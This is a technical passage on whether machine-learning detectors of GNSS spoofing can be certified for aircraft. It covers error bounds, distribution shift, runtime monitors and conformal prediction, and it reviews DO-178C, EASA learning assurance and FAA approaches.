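Nabi et al.'s logistic regression has four weights. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, the number of possible models, N, is 2¹²⁸, and ln N is about 89. Supporting a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 92,000 independent training examples, compared with 3,000 examples held out from training. For a neural network with a million weights, ln N is about 22 million, and the same claim takes 22 billion training examples. With 210,000 examples, the upper limit on the network's error rate would be about 10,600%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

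Reusing test data raises the limit given by the formula. If a team tries 1,000 versions of a detector on the same held-out recordings and keeps one that makes no errors, N is 1,000 and the limit rises from 3/n to 9.9/n. The team then needs over three times as much data to support the same claim.

Researchers have derived tighter bounds that don't simply count the possible models. EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to investigate whether such bounds could support approval. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final report*, from May 2024, describes trials on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones. The bounds could be precise enough to give some confidence that moderately sized networks would keep performing as they did in tests,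 but they were inconclusive for deep networks. The consortium also warns that developers can misread the bounds, since some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with how well it generalises.

The formula above assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples (the next section describes what happens when they do not). The MLEAP Consortium found almost no tools made specifically for checking whether a data set is complete and representative. An objective check would require knowing the full range and distribution of what the system will encounter, including, for spoofing, attacks nobody has yet devised.

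The consortium recommends combining bounds with statistical tests, simulations and a close study of the errors. A score of 95% does not show whether the errors are isolated or concentrated in a few attacks.

### Overbounding extrapolates too

SBAS and GBAS lack direct evidence at one in ten million, so it would be unfair to reject learned detectors for lacking it too. The overbounds used in SBAS and GBAS extend the error distribution well beyond the measurements, which makes the estimated probabilities sensitive to small mistakes. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the overbound's, an error beyond 5.33 of the overbound's standard deviations becomes 13 times as likely. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses claiming very low accident probabilities "are so often wrong", and satellite navigation should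 not be exempt from this warning.

Overbounding still has a better basis for its extrapolation. A range error is a single number, and engineers know a good deal about what makes it grow. A slightly steeper ionospheric gradient causes a slightly larger error, so measurements from severe storms are useful evidence about slightly worse storms. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers in conventional fields can design for more stress than they expect, because they can identify the stress and the system responds to it smoothly. Software usually offers neither advantage. There is also no obvious way to rank spoofing attacks so that a detector that catches the hard ones can be assumed to catch all the easier ones.

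A safety margin also helps an error bound more than it helps a learned detector. WAAS broadcasts bounds about three times the normal values, which protects against many mistakes in the error model but somewhat reduces availability. Lowering a learned detector's threshold helps only with attacks that score just below it. At any usable threshold, the detector will miss an attack that it scores as perfectly clean.

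In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, the designers of an augmentation system have a justified belief before the final test begins, based on physics and decades of measurements. Engineers may be able to justify a similar belief about a learned detector's false alerts. Clean signals come from nature and known equipment, so engineers could collect the detector's scores over many flights and overbound them as they do range errors. For missed attacks, they would need a comparable reason to believe that future attacks will resemble past ones.

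## How learned detectors behave on signals they have not seen

The error limits in the previous section hold only if future signals resemble the recorded ones. Some will not, because no set of recordings covers every aircraft, region and season, and attackers can change their methods. Engineers call such a change distribution shift, and they call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution. Marata and colleagues say one of the main problems with existing interference detectors is that they are accurate only on data similar to their training data.

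### What changes between training and flight

| Change | Effect on the detector's inputs |
|---|---|
| Attack method | A spoofer can match the true signals' power or move the position slowly, so power readings and clock jumps stay near normal. A different transmitter also has different hardware imperfections. |
| Jammer waveform | The interference has a new pattern in time and frequency, even if its average power is the same. |
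| Receiver and antenna | Sampling rate, filters and amplifier gain alter the power readings, the noise level and the shape of the correlation peak. |
| Reflections from the aircraft | Early and late correlator readings change, as do signal strengths and residuals. |
| Disturbed ionosphere | Signals flicker in strength and phase, and the code and carrier measurements drift apart. |
| Region | The satellites' elevations, their usual signal strengths and the background radio noise are different. |
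| New satellites and signals | A new type of code has a correlation peak of a different shape, and the number of inputs may change. |

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where the data look different but mean the same, from semantic shift, where the content is new. Changing the antenna causes a covariate shift, since a clean signal is still clean, while a new kind of attack is a semantic shift.

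Most rows of the table describe harmless changes that shift the detector's inputs and may cause false alerts. Engineers can prepare for these by recording clean signals with more antennas, in more places and during more storms. The attack method is harder to prepare for because a good attack may hardly change the inputs.

### A confident mistake

Suppose a detector has a single input, x, the rise in total received power in decibels. Its training data contain clean signals near 0 dB and spoofers that raise the power by about 10 dB. Logistic regression puts the boundary halfway between them, at 5 dB, with a slope of 1 per decibel:

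spoofing probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 5)))

A clean signal gets a spoofing probability of 0.7%, and a typical spoofer from the training data gets 99.3%. Of the two TEXBAT attacks described earlier, the one that raised the power by 8 dB would get 95%, but the one that raised it by 2.3 dB would get only 6%.

A spoofer that matches the power of the true signals more closely might add just 0.5 dB, about as much as seven false signals, each as strong as a true one, would add in the earlier power example. The exponent is then 4.5, so the detector gives a spoofing probability of only 1/91, or 1.1%, although it has never processed an attack like this one.

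The detector's estimate of 1.1% would be reasonable if attacks in flight raised the power as much as those in training. If most attackers instead matched the power of authentic signals, perhaps half of all signals at 0.5 dB would be false, but the detector would still output 1.1%.

Lowering the alarm threshold to 1% would catch this attack, but the detector would then give a warning whenever the power rose by 0.4 dB, and harmless changes in the radio environment could easily cause such a rise. More training on the same recordings would make the attack harder to detect. The two groups are so far apart that a steeper curve fits them even better, and with a slope of 2 per decibel, the detector would assign the attack a spoofing probability of 0.01%.

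Real detectors have inputs besides power, and a power-matched attack might show up in one of them. But if power alone separates the training examples, training may give the other inputs little weight, even those that would reveal the attack.

### Testing on another collection

Some researchers have measured the effect of distribution shift by holding out a whole collection of recordings from training. In *Detection of Ongoing GPS Spoofing Using A Convolutional Neural Network*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, Pettersson (2026) used a neural network designed for images to classify the maps that a receiver makes when it searches for a satellite as authentic or spoofed. Each map shows how well the signal matches at each combination of code delay and frequency shift. A spoofed signal may add another peak, or it may be so strong that only its own peak remains above the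 noise.

Pettersson trained the network on simulated signals, then trained it further on either OAKBAT or the Finnish FGI recordings. The middle columns of the table show the balanced accuracy for each attack recording. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of spoofed maps classified correctly and the share of clean maps classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | OAKBAT attacks | FGI attacks | False alerts on a clean OAKBAT recording |
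|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 79–87% | 41–54% | 28% |
| Simulation, then OAKBAT | 96–99% | 38–52% | 11% |
| Simulation, then FGI | 22–36% | 83–96% | 81% |

The network trained on OAKBAT scored 97% and 99% on two OAKBAT attacks that were not in its training data, but it did no better than guessing on the FGI collection. Testing it only on those two attacks would have wrongly suggested that it generalised well. Its scores on three of the four FGI recordings imply that it classified nearly every signal as spoofed, whether or not it was.

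Training on FGI fixed most of that but ruined the performance on OAKBAT. (The thesis also lists plain accuracies of 55% to 59% for these OAKBAT attacks, which are arithmetically incompatible with the balanced figures. Both are poor, since calling every signal spoofed would have been right at least 71% of the time.)

Pettersson could not isolate the cause. The simulated and OAKBAT signals have 5 million samples a second and 16 bits per sample, while the FGI signals have 26 million and 8 bits, so Pettersson had to resample them. FGI also recorded authentic signals from the sky, whereas OAKBAT simulated them. The network may have relied on the noise level or the exact shape of the peak, both of which depend on the recording equipment. If so, a detector could lose accuracy when an airline changes its receivers, even if the attacks stay the same.

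### Moving to another place

A road test suggests that a detector's score can remain informative when conditions differ from those in training. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) trained a neural network on the differences between a car's satellite positions and its motion-sensor data. They then tested it with the same alarm threshold at another location, where trees blocked part of the sky.

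| | Familiar data | New location |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| Missed spoofed samples | 4.3% | 0.06% |

At one decision a second, false alerts would rise from about 31 an hour to more than 450. Yet a spoofed sample at the new location still got a higher score than a clean one 99.99% of the time. All the scores had moved up, so the old threshold was too low. Engineers could raise it using clean recordings from the new location.

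The clean and spoofed data at the new location come from separate recording sessions, so the 99.99% may partly reflect differences between the sessions rather than the spoofing. The collection also has too few attacks to show how the detector would handle a different attack method.

Sabir and colleagues compared their network with four others by F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alerts. Theirs scored best on the familiar data but came fourth of the five at the new location. Most developers choose a model by its score on familiar data, so they may not pick the one that performs best in new conditions.

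Neither experiment involved an aircraft. The closest evidence from flight is the Swiss helicopter study, whose detector found only 38% of the flights with interference when tested on helicopters excluded from training.

### Training for attacks outside the collection

New attack methods mainly cause missed detections. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* summarises two earlier sets of tests in which researchers trained detectors on some recordings and tested them on others. In the first, a detector that scored over 99% on familiar TEXBAT data generally fell to between 62% and 78% on other recordings, and to 44% on the attack that holds the signal strength steady. In the second, which used TEXBAT and OAKBAT, scores ranged from 52% to 99.9%. Detectors trained on complex attacks did better on simple ones than detectors trained on simple attacks did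 on complex ones.

Marata, Bhuiyan and Lohan (2025), in *On Cross-Testing Datasets for RF-Fingerprinting Based Deep-Learning GNSS Spoofing Detection*, conclude that accuracy on other data sets can exceed 90% with the right training data. This helps in choosing among existing recordings, but nobody can tell in advance which of them will resemble the next attack.

Training on more varied data helps a detector handle some changes. Zelinka and colleagues, for example, simulated landings worldwide and removed some satellites' signals, which prepares a detector for new regions and missing satellites. It helps less with new attack methods, because the simulator produces only two types of attack.

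Another approach is to build a physical law into the training. A receiver can use both the code and the carrier wave to measure changes in its distance from a satellite, and the two measurements should agree apart from noise and ionospheric effects. TranSpread's *Teaching AI the laws of navigation* (2026), a press release about work at China's National University of Defense Technology, describes a network that is penalised during training for predictions that conflict with this rule. Its accuracy exceeded 98% on familiar scenarios, and it retained at least 92.7% of its accuracy on ten unseen ones. If retention means the ratio of the two accuracies, a detector with 98% accuracy on familiar scenarios could fall to about 91% on unseen ones.

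This result is the most encouraging of the group. The network outperformed an ordinary network of similar design by 23.5% and a conventional test of the same rule by 46.2%. But it was still wrong on up to one signal in eleven, which is far too often for use in aircraft.

The rule also has exceptions. An ionospheric storm makes code and carrier disagree by twice the change in delay, so the 4-metre change in a minute mentioned earlier would produce an 8-metre difference without any attack. Some spoofers also keep code and carrier consistent. According to *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (2017), the carrier phase changed consistently with the movement of the false code in two of the TEXBAT attacks, while in three others it stayed at a constant offset. A detector that relies on this rule would have less evidence of the first two attacks.

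### Adapting with labelled samples

Reports of over 99% accuracy on "unseen" attacks need a careful reading. The meta-learning study reached that figure even on the TEXBAT attack that had reduced the earlier detector to 44%, but its network first adapted to each new attack. Meta-learning looks for starting weights θ from which a few corrections are enough to learn a new task. Each correction is

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

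where L measures the errors on a small set of labelled samples from the new attack, ∇L is the direction in which the errors grow fastest, and α is the size of the step. In one comparison, five samples of each class were enough for the network to learn well, while an ordinary network still made large errors.

The labelled and test samples come from the same recordings, which the researchers cut into 4-millisecond pieces. *A cross scenario GNSS spoofing detection method* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports up to 10.54% better accuracy from labelling 5% of the data in a new setting.

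These methods could shorten the time between discovering a new attack and updating the detectors. They cannot help the first crew that encounters the attack, because someone has to recognise it before anyone can label it.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector that can't be accurate on every input might still identify the inputs on which it is unreliable. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual an input is compared with the training data and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

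The range check described earlier misses unusual combinations of measurements, which a distance measure can detect. The Mahalanobis distance D from the centre of the training data is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of measurements, μ is their mean in the training data, and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose two satellites' signal strengths usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 standard deviations above their means, D is 2.1, which is unremarkable. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, D is 8.9, although each reading is within its usual range. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest training examples, which works better when the data form several clusters.

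Score-based detectors use the classifier's output and reject an input if the classifier is not confident in either class. They need little extra computation because the classifier has already calculated that output. But the classifier gives the power-matched spoofer a 98.9% probability of being clean, so a rule that rejects anything below 95% confidence would accept it.

An ensemble consists of several models trained with different starting weights or different samples of the data. If their outputs differ, the input may be unfamiliar. Researchers call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty and distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. *Evaluating ML Robustness in GNSS Interference Classification, Characterization & Localization* (2024) examines both in a comparison of 129 image-processing models on recordings of interference. However, the models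 in an ensemble can all make the same mistake. Three versions of the power model with boundaries at 4.5, 5 and 5.5 dB would give the power-matched spoofer probabilities of 1.8%, 1.1% and 0.7%, and this close agreement would wrongly suggest that the result is reliable.

A detector that relies on an autoencoder's reconstruction error can also miss new inputs, because the patterns it learned for compressing clean signals may describe a false signal too.

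No method of this kind can detect a difference that its inputs don't contain. Suppose clean power readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 dB. A power-matched spoofer that adds 0.5 dB shifts the reading by only one standard deviation, which is within the normal range even if the detector has never seen the attack.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Dario and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that out-of-distribution detection is only a rough guide to a model's errors. A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. The power detector can do both:

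| Signal | Power rise | Spoofing probability | Unlike the training data? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 dB | 0.7% | No | Yes |
| Power-matched spoofer | 0.5 dB | 1.1% | No | No |
| Very strong spoofer | 25 dB | Over 99.999% | Yes | Yes |
| Clean, with a new antenna amplifier | 20 dB | Over 99.999% | Yes | No |

A rule that rejects unfamiliar inputs would prevent the mistake with the amplifier but not the one with the power-matched spoofer. It would also reject the strong spoofer, which the detector had classified correctly.

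Dario and colleagues separate three kinds of monitor. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the stated conditions for using the model are met. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks for unusual inputs. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the model's internal values or output for signs that the model itself is failing. By this definition, many methods that researchers call OOD detectors, including confidence scores and most ensembles, are OMS monitors.

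The researchers tested an operational design domain (ODD) monitor, an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor and an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor on a neural network that finds runways in camera images, so the percentages they report may not apply to satellite signals. The network was trained on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. The ODD monitor checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within a normal landing approach. The OOD monitor measured four properties of each image, such as brightness, and rejected images with extreme values. The OMS monitor recorded the ranges of the network's internal values when its output was correct, and rejected images that produced values outside those ranges.

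Without monitors, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The percentages below follow from the published results:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 11% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 39% |

Rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so the three monitors together did only slightly better than chance. The OOD monitor alone was hardly better than chance. The OMS monitor caught the most errors per image rejected, nearly twice as many as random rejection would.

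When Dario and colleagues corrupted the images with the mildest random noise, the OOD monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, it caught only 16% of the errors, presumably because the blur hardly affected the four properties. Dario and colleagues consider heavy rejection acceptable for rare corruptions, but it would be less acceptable to a crew that crosses a jammed region every day.

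They conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use. The ODD monitor would have another problem in a satellite detector. The runway version needs the aircraft's position, which Dario and colleagues suggest taking from a GPS-like sensor, but a spoofing detector can't rely on that position to decide whether it is working under its intended conditions.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

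Conformal prediction, which Dario and colleagues list among the methods for estimating uncertainty, has a mathematical guarantee that requires no assumptions about how the model works or the shape of the error distribution.

Suppose engineers have one clean recording from each of 999 flights, none of them used in training. They calculate the detector's score for each, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set the alarm threshold at the 990th. If the next clean flight comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the probability of a false alert is 1%.

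For n recordings and a permitted false alert probability α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

The formula works only if k is no larger than n, so α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Meeting the continuity limit of 8 in a million per 15 seconds would take about 125,000 independent clean recordings. Engineers can limit missed detections the same way, using the scores of recorded attacks, but TEXBAT has only eight attacks, so the lowest miss rate they could guarantee is one in nine, or 11%.

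The guarantee also holds only on average across flights. If ionospheric storms affect 5% of flights, a detector with a false alert rate of 20% during storms and zero otherwise still meets a 1% limit. Aviation, however, usually requires protection for each aircraft in its actual conditions. Engineers could set a separate threshold for storms if they had enough storm recordings.

The argument assumes that the new score is equally likely to take any place in the order, a property statisticians call exchangeability. Distribution shift violates this assumption. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution, so that the 1% threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If a new antenna raises every score by one standard deviation, the false alert rate rises from 1% to 9%. Sabir and colleagues' network, which did not use conformal prediction, had a somewhat larger increase in false alerts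 when it moved to another location.

A limited guarantee still holds if the shift is small. If d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event, the error rate is at most α + d. In the antenna example, d is 0.38, so the bound is 39%, well above the actual 9%. For a new attack whose scores look like those of clean signals, d may be close to 1, which would make the bound useless.

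Engineers can correct the threshold if they know how the distribution has changed. For instance, if an airline is about to fly twice as often near the equator, engineers can give its equatorial recordings more weight. But weighting cannot account for a kind of attack that is missing from the recordings.

### When the attacker chooses the input

The shifts described so far were accidental or came from changes in the methods attackers commonly use. An attacker can also target a particular detector by searching for inputs that it misclassifies. Researchers have done this with images, causing a network to give the wrong answer by making changes too small for a person to notice. Dario and colleagues count these errors as falling within the training distribution, so an OOD monitor may accept the altered inputs.

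An attacker who tests many variants of an attack can find one that escapes detection, even if the detector has a low miss rate. Suppose the attacker buys a receiver and tries 1,000 variants on it, each with an independent 99.9% chance of detection. The chance that at least one goes undetected is 63%.

Spoofing an aircraft is harder than altering an image file. The false signals have to travel through the air and mix with the true ones, and the attacker may not know the exact strength and phase of the true signals at the antenna. To succeed, the false signals must also change the position or time that the receiver calculates. An attack variant that works in a laboratory may fail against a moving aircraft. These obstacles reduce the attacker's choices, but nobody has derived a reliable upper limit on the detector's miss rate from them.

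If a detector has an out-of-distribution monitor, an attacker must also make the false signals look ordinary to that monitor. The difficulty depends mainly on what the monitor measures. An attacker can adjust a transmitter's power fairly easily, but cannot make signals from one antenna arrive from ten directions or change what the aircraft's accelerometers measure.

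## What the approval rules ask, and how far they admit trained models

Nobody can measure how often a learned detector will miss attacks that nobody has made yet. An authority approving such a detector would therefore have to rely partly on how its developers built it. Aviation authorities already do this with ordinary software, whose rare mistakes are just as hard to measure. But the rules for ordinary software assume that people write it from requirements, and that assumption fits trained models poorly at almost every step of development.

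### From hazard to code

Developers of airborne systems usually follow four standards. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the first two in the table, and RTCA publishes the other two. EUROCAE issues equivalents under its own numbers.

| Step | Standard | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | ARP4761A | List the ways each function can fail and the harm each failure could do, which sets the design assurance level |
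| System development | ARP4754B | Write the system's requirements, check that they are right and complete, and divide them among software and hardware |
| Software | DO-178C | Refine the requirements until a programmer can write code from them, then trace and test the code |
| Hardware | DO-254 | Do similar work for complex electronics, such as programmable chips |

The design assurance level determines how much developers have to show. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. The number drops sharply after C because level D developers must show that the software meets its overall requirements, but not that the code follows a detailed design.

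RAIM fits these steps easily. An engineer writes the formulas for the residuals and the threshold, and a programmer codes them. A reviewer can match each line of code to a formula, and a tester can compare the output with a hand calculation.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) concludes that the same standards are not sufficient on their own for machine learning, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, so they know the problem as applicants for approval.

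### "Detect spoofing" as a requirement

The safety assessment hardly changes for a learned detector, because it considers the harm a failure could cause, regardless of how the detector works. If the detector protects an LPV approach, the harm from a missed attack still indicates level B.

The first difficulty is writing a testable requirement. "Detect spoofing" is too vague. A better version might require an alert within six seconds whenever false signals move the position by more than 40 metres horizontally or 35 metres vertically, and at most one false alert in 100,000 hours. A tester could then judge any single trial, but the requirement still doesn't specify which false signals the detector has to handle. An engineer can calculate the worst case for a fault on one satellite because its effect is a single number, the range error. A spoofer can vary the power, timing and phase of ten or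 more signals from moment to moment, and nobody has a formula for the worst combination.

Developers fill this gap with labelled readings. Each one is in effect a requirement, and a seven-minute TEXBAT recording contains 210,000 of them, far more than anyone will review one by one.

Labelling the data also involves decisions that affect safety. Whoever labels it must choose whether spoofing starts when the false signals arrive or when they begin to move the position, and the model will learn that choice. They must also decide whether to count repeaters that bring real satellite signals into a hangar for maintenance, since these make a receiver compute a false position too. The labels in the Swiss helicopter study came from an older, rule-based method, so a model could learn them perfectly and meet its requirements while reproducing that method's mistakes.

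### Tracing the weights

Suppose the detector is a small neural network that takes 40 readings, four from each of ten satellites, and passes them through two layers of 64 units to produce one score. It has 6,849 adjustable numbers, including the constant added at each unit.

For software at level C and above, DO-178C requires a detailed design from which a programmer can write the code without further information. The network's code easily meets this requirement. It only multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero, and a reviewer can check it in an afternoon. But the code would be the same for a network that recognised runways. The 6,849 parameters make this network a spoofing detector, and no engineer could have specified their values in advance.

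Developers also trace backwards, from code to requirements. Code that corresponds to no requirement may do something nobody wanted, so they must justify it or remove it. Every weight in the network traces to the same requirement, "detect spoofing", so this check would flag none of them, even if Pettersson's network relied on features of the recording equipment.

This problem is more serious for larger models. Nabi et al.'s logistic regression has four weights, and an engineer can work out what each one does and whether its sign makes sense. An engineer could not do this for a network with a million weights, or even for a much smaller one.

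### Full coverage from one test

Developers of level C software must also check that their tests executed every statement in the program. At level B, the tests must also have made each decision in the code come out both true and false, and level A adds a stricter check on the conditions inside each decision. Code that never ran suggests that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code serves no purpose. If RAIM software has a branch for when only four satellites are in view, and every test used ten, the coverage report will show that the branch never ran.

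The same few lines of code calculate every unit in the network, and their only decision is whether the sum is negative. A single test with both negative and positive sums executes every line and takes the decision both ways. Bezzecchi and colleagues also note that one test case can achieve 100% coverage. Because the decision has only one condition, the same test would satisfy even the level A check.

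Each of the 128 units in the two layers outputs either zero or a positive number, which gives up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) combinations, and the network applies a different linear formula in each. Many of these combinations can never occur, but the coverage report would show 100% after a test of only one.

Coverage is a little more informative for LightGBM because its decision trees consist of branches. A model with 100 trees and 31 endpoints per tree has 3,100 endpoints, and a tool can list those that no test reached. But no requirement specifies what each endpoint should output, so reaching one does not show that its output is right.

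### From the training computer to the aircraft

Engineers train models on powerful computers with software that is often unsuitable for safety-critical equipment, then convert the models to run on a small processor in the aircraft. The conversion can change the results. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 40 readings, each about 1 in size, and the weights lie between −1 and 1. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 can change it by up to 0.004, so the score can change by up to 0.16.

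A small shift in a detector's scores can double its false alerts, because the alarm threshold is far out in the tail of the score distribution. If clean scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 4.42 above their mean, about 5 clean readings in a million cause a false alert. Raising every score by 0.16 increases this to about 10 in a million.

DO-178C and DO-254 can still cover the converted code and the processor, but they cannot establish whether the converted model still behaves like the one the developers trained and tested. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers must check this after integrating the model into the larger system, because checking any single software or hardware item is not enough.

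### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA proposes learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to show that a trained model meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. The agency first set out the approach in 2021 and expanded it in a 2024 concept paper. EASA says the paper's objectives are usable but not yet definitive guidance.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side and tests working back up the right. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. The first V covers the data and the trained model, and the second covers turning that model into aircraft software and hardware. For a spoofing detector, the main steps would be:

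| Step | What the developers would have to show |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The permitted rates of missed attacks and false alerts, and the conditions in which they apply |
| Data management | The recordings cover those conditions and have correct labels, and the test recordings are separate from the training ones |
| Training | Which data and settings produced each version of the model |
| Model verification | The model performs well enough on independent recordings, and small changes in its inputs do not upset it |
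| Implementation | The aircraft version gives the same results as the trained model |
| Integration | The detector meets its requirements in a real receiver with a real antenna |

The stated conditions form the operational design domain. For this detector, they might include the receiver and antenna types, frequency bands, latitudes, bank angles and degree of ionospheric disturbance. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest draft, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. Even if reviewers cannot find out why a weight has its value, they can check whether the developers tested the model in the conditions it will meet in flight.

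Much of this would help, because the data objectives target the weaknesses that made published results hard to trust. Shuffling neighbouring readings from one recording into both the training and test data, as Nabi et al. did, would not count as independent testing. A detector that works with only one kind of recording equipment should fail when the domain lists several receivers. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that changing the processor or its software calls for a new analysis of which evidence still holds.

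There are also too few attack recordings to cover the domain. A domain with four antenna installations, four bands of latitude, three degrees of ionospheric disturbance and five kinds of attack would have 240 combinations. To show a miss rate of at most 1 in 100 in each combination, the detector would have to catch all of 300 attacks per combination, or 72,000 in total, and TEXBAT has eight. The developers could pool combinations they had good reason to think were alike, but they would have to defend that choice.

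Listing kinds of attack in a detector's domain creates another problem, because the crew has no way of knowing when an attack falls outside the list. If the domain covers only spoofers with one antenna, an attacker can use several. By contrast, when a camera system's domain excludes fog, the crew can see the fog and avoid using the system.

EASA also wants the system to be explainable, in technical detail for engineers and investigators and more simply for the crew. A pilot might only need to know that ten signals seem to come from one direction. The system must also record data so the company can watch for problems in service. Those records would be valuable evidence about false alerts, but much less useful for studying missed attacks.

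### Objectives that nobody can yet verify

Some of EASA's objectives require evidence that nobody knows how to produce. The clearest case is LM-04, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as requiring quantifiable generalisation bounds. EASA funded the MLEAP project partly to find practical ways of producing such bounds, but the project found them inconclusive for deep networks. It also found almost no tools designed to check whether a data set is complete and representative, although the data objectives depend on both.

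An applicant with a deep network would then have to either report a bound that is mathematically correct but useless, like the limit of 10,600% for a million weights in the earlier example, or persuade the authority that extensive testing is good enough. In the second case, the decision would depend on judgement and the objective would add little.

A reviewer can determine whether each DO-178C objective has been met, for example whether the tests executed every statement. Meeting the objectives doesn't prove the absence of bugs, as defenders of learning assurance can point out, but the belief that it leads to safe software is based on decades of flying with software developed this way. Learning assurance has no comparable record, and some of its objectives are much harder to verify because they concern the result itself, such as whether the model generalises.

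The problem is smaller for simple models such as Nabi et al.'s, for which even a crude bound needs far fewer examples. An applicant might reasonably choose a slightly less accurate model because they can meet the objectives for it.

### Evidence about the finished model

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI contains principles but no detailed certification rules, and the agency wants to learn from individual projects first. It distinguishes "learned" models, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" models, which continue to change, and it will approve learned models first. It also wants to start with non-critical functions and move to more critical ones as it gains experience.

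Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the emphasis on process in ED-324/ARP6983, the standard that industry is drafting for learning assurance. It would rather see evidence about the model that will actually fly. At meetings with industry, it described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements:

- precision, meaning how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data
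- behaviour, both inside the operational design domain and outside it
- expected error in use
- level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity to changes in the input
- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs

For spoofing detectors, there's a good case for preferring evidence about the finished model to evidence about how it was developed. A team can follow every step of a process carefully and still train a detector that misses a common attack, and only tests on the finished detector would reveal it. Evidence about the finished model also doesn't depend on trusting the developer's account of how it was built.

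But a detector can do well on some of these characteristics and still fail at its job. The earlier detector that used only received power gave the power-matched spoofer a 1.1% probability of being false. Raising the power by another 0.1 decibels changes the output only to 1.2%, so the detector scores very well on sensitivity where it misses the attack. Its expected error would also look good if the test recordings contained only strong spoofers. Both measurements would be accurate. Checking data completeness should expose the problem, but completeness is the characteristic that nobody can demonstrate for attacks.

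The FAA's approach therefore has the same test-data limits as any other. But it requires the applicant to state expected error and confidence as numbers, so a reviewer can ask how many independent attacks those numbers are based on.

### The Overarching Properties

The FAA has also worked with NASA and industry on a more general alternative to objectives tied to particular development steps. Under this alternative, an applicant would argue, with evidence, that the system has three properties, called the Overarching Properties.

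Intent means that the written description of what the system should do correctly and completely reflects what people want from it. Correctness means that the system does what the description states under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the system the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

A learned detector fits this scheme better than it fits DO-178C, because none of the scheme's properties refers to code, tracing or coverage. The developers could argue for correctness using whatever combination of tests, simulations and analysis of the model suits the detector.

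Intent is much harder to establish because "detect spoofing" is hard to write as a requirement. A complete description would have to cover attacks that nobody has devised yet. Foreseeable operating conditions raise a similar problem, because an authority would have to decide whether a new attack was foreseeable.

Innocuity is hard to show for a different reason. In ordinary software, the extra part might be a maintenance routine left in the program, and an engineer can show that it never runs in flight. In a network, any unwanted behaviour comes from the same weights as the wanted behaviour, so there is no separate part to isolate. The developers would have to show that the detector as a whole does nothing harmful, even when its inputs are strange.

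The properties are useful for organising an argument and for seeing where it is weak. They don't supply the missing evidence about future attacks.

### The documents as of December 2026

No authority has yet finished a set of rules for approving learned airborne equipment in general. The main documents stand as follows:

| Document | Date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | 2024 | Published, without detailed rules |
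| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published, not binding |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026 and still awaited responses in September |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft, with comments due by 12 August |
| EASA's second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | Still to come in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Planned for June 2026, then for 31 December | Draft in late October |

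EASA publishes draft rules for comment as notices of proposed amendment (NPAs). On its page for NPA 2025-07, it describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

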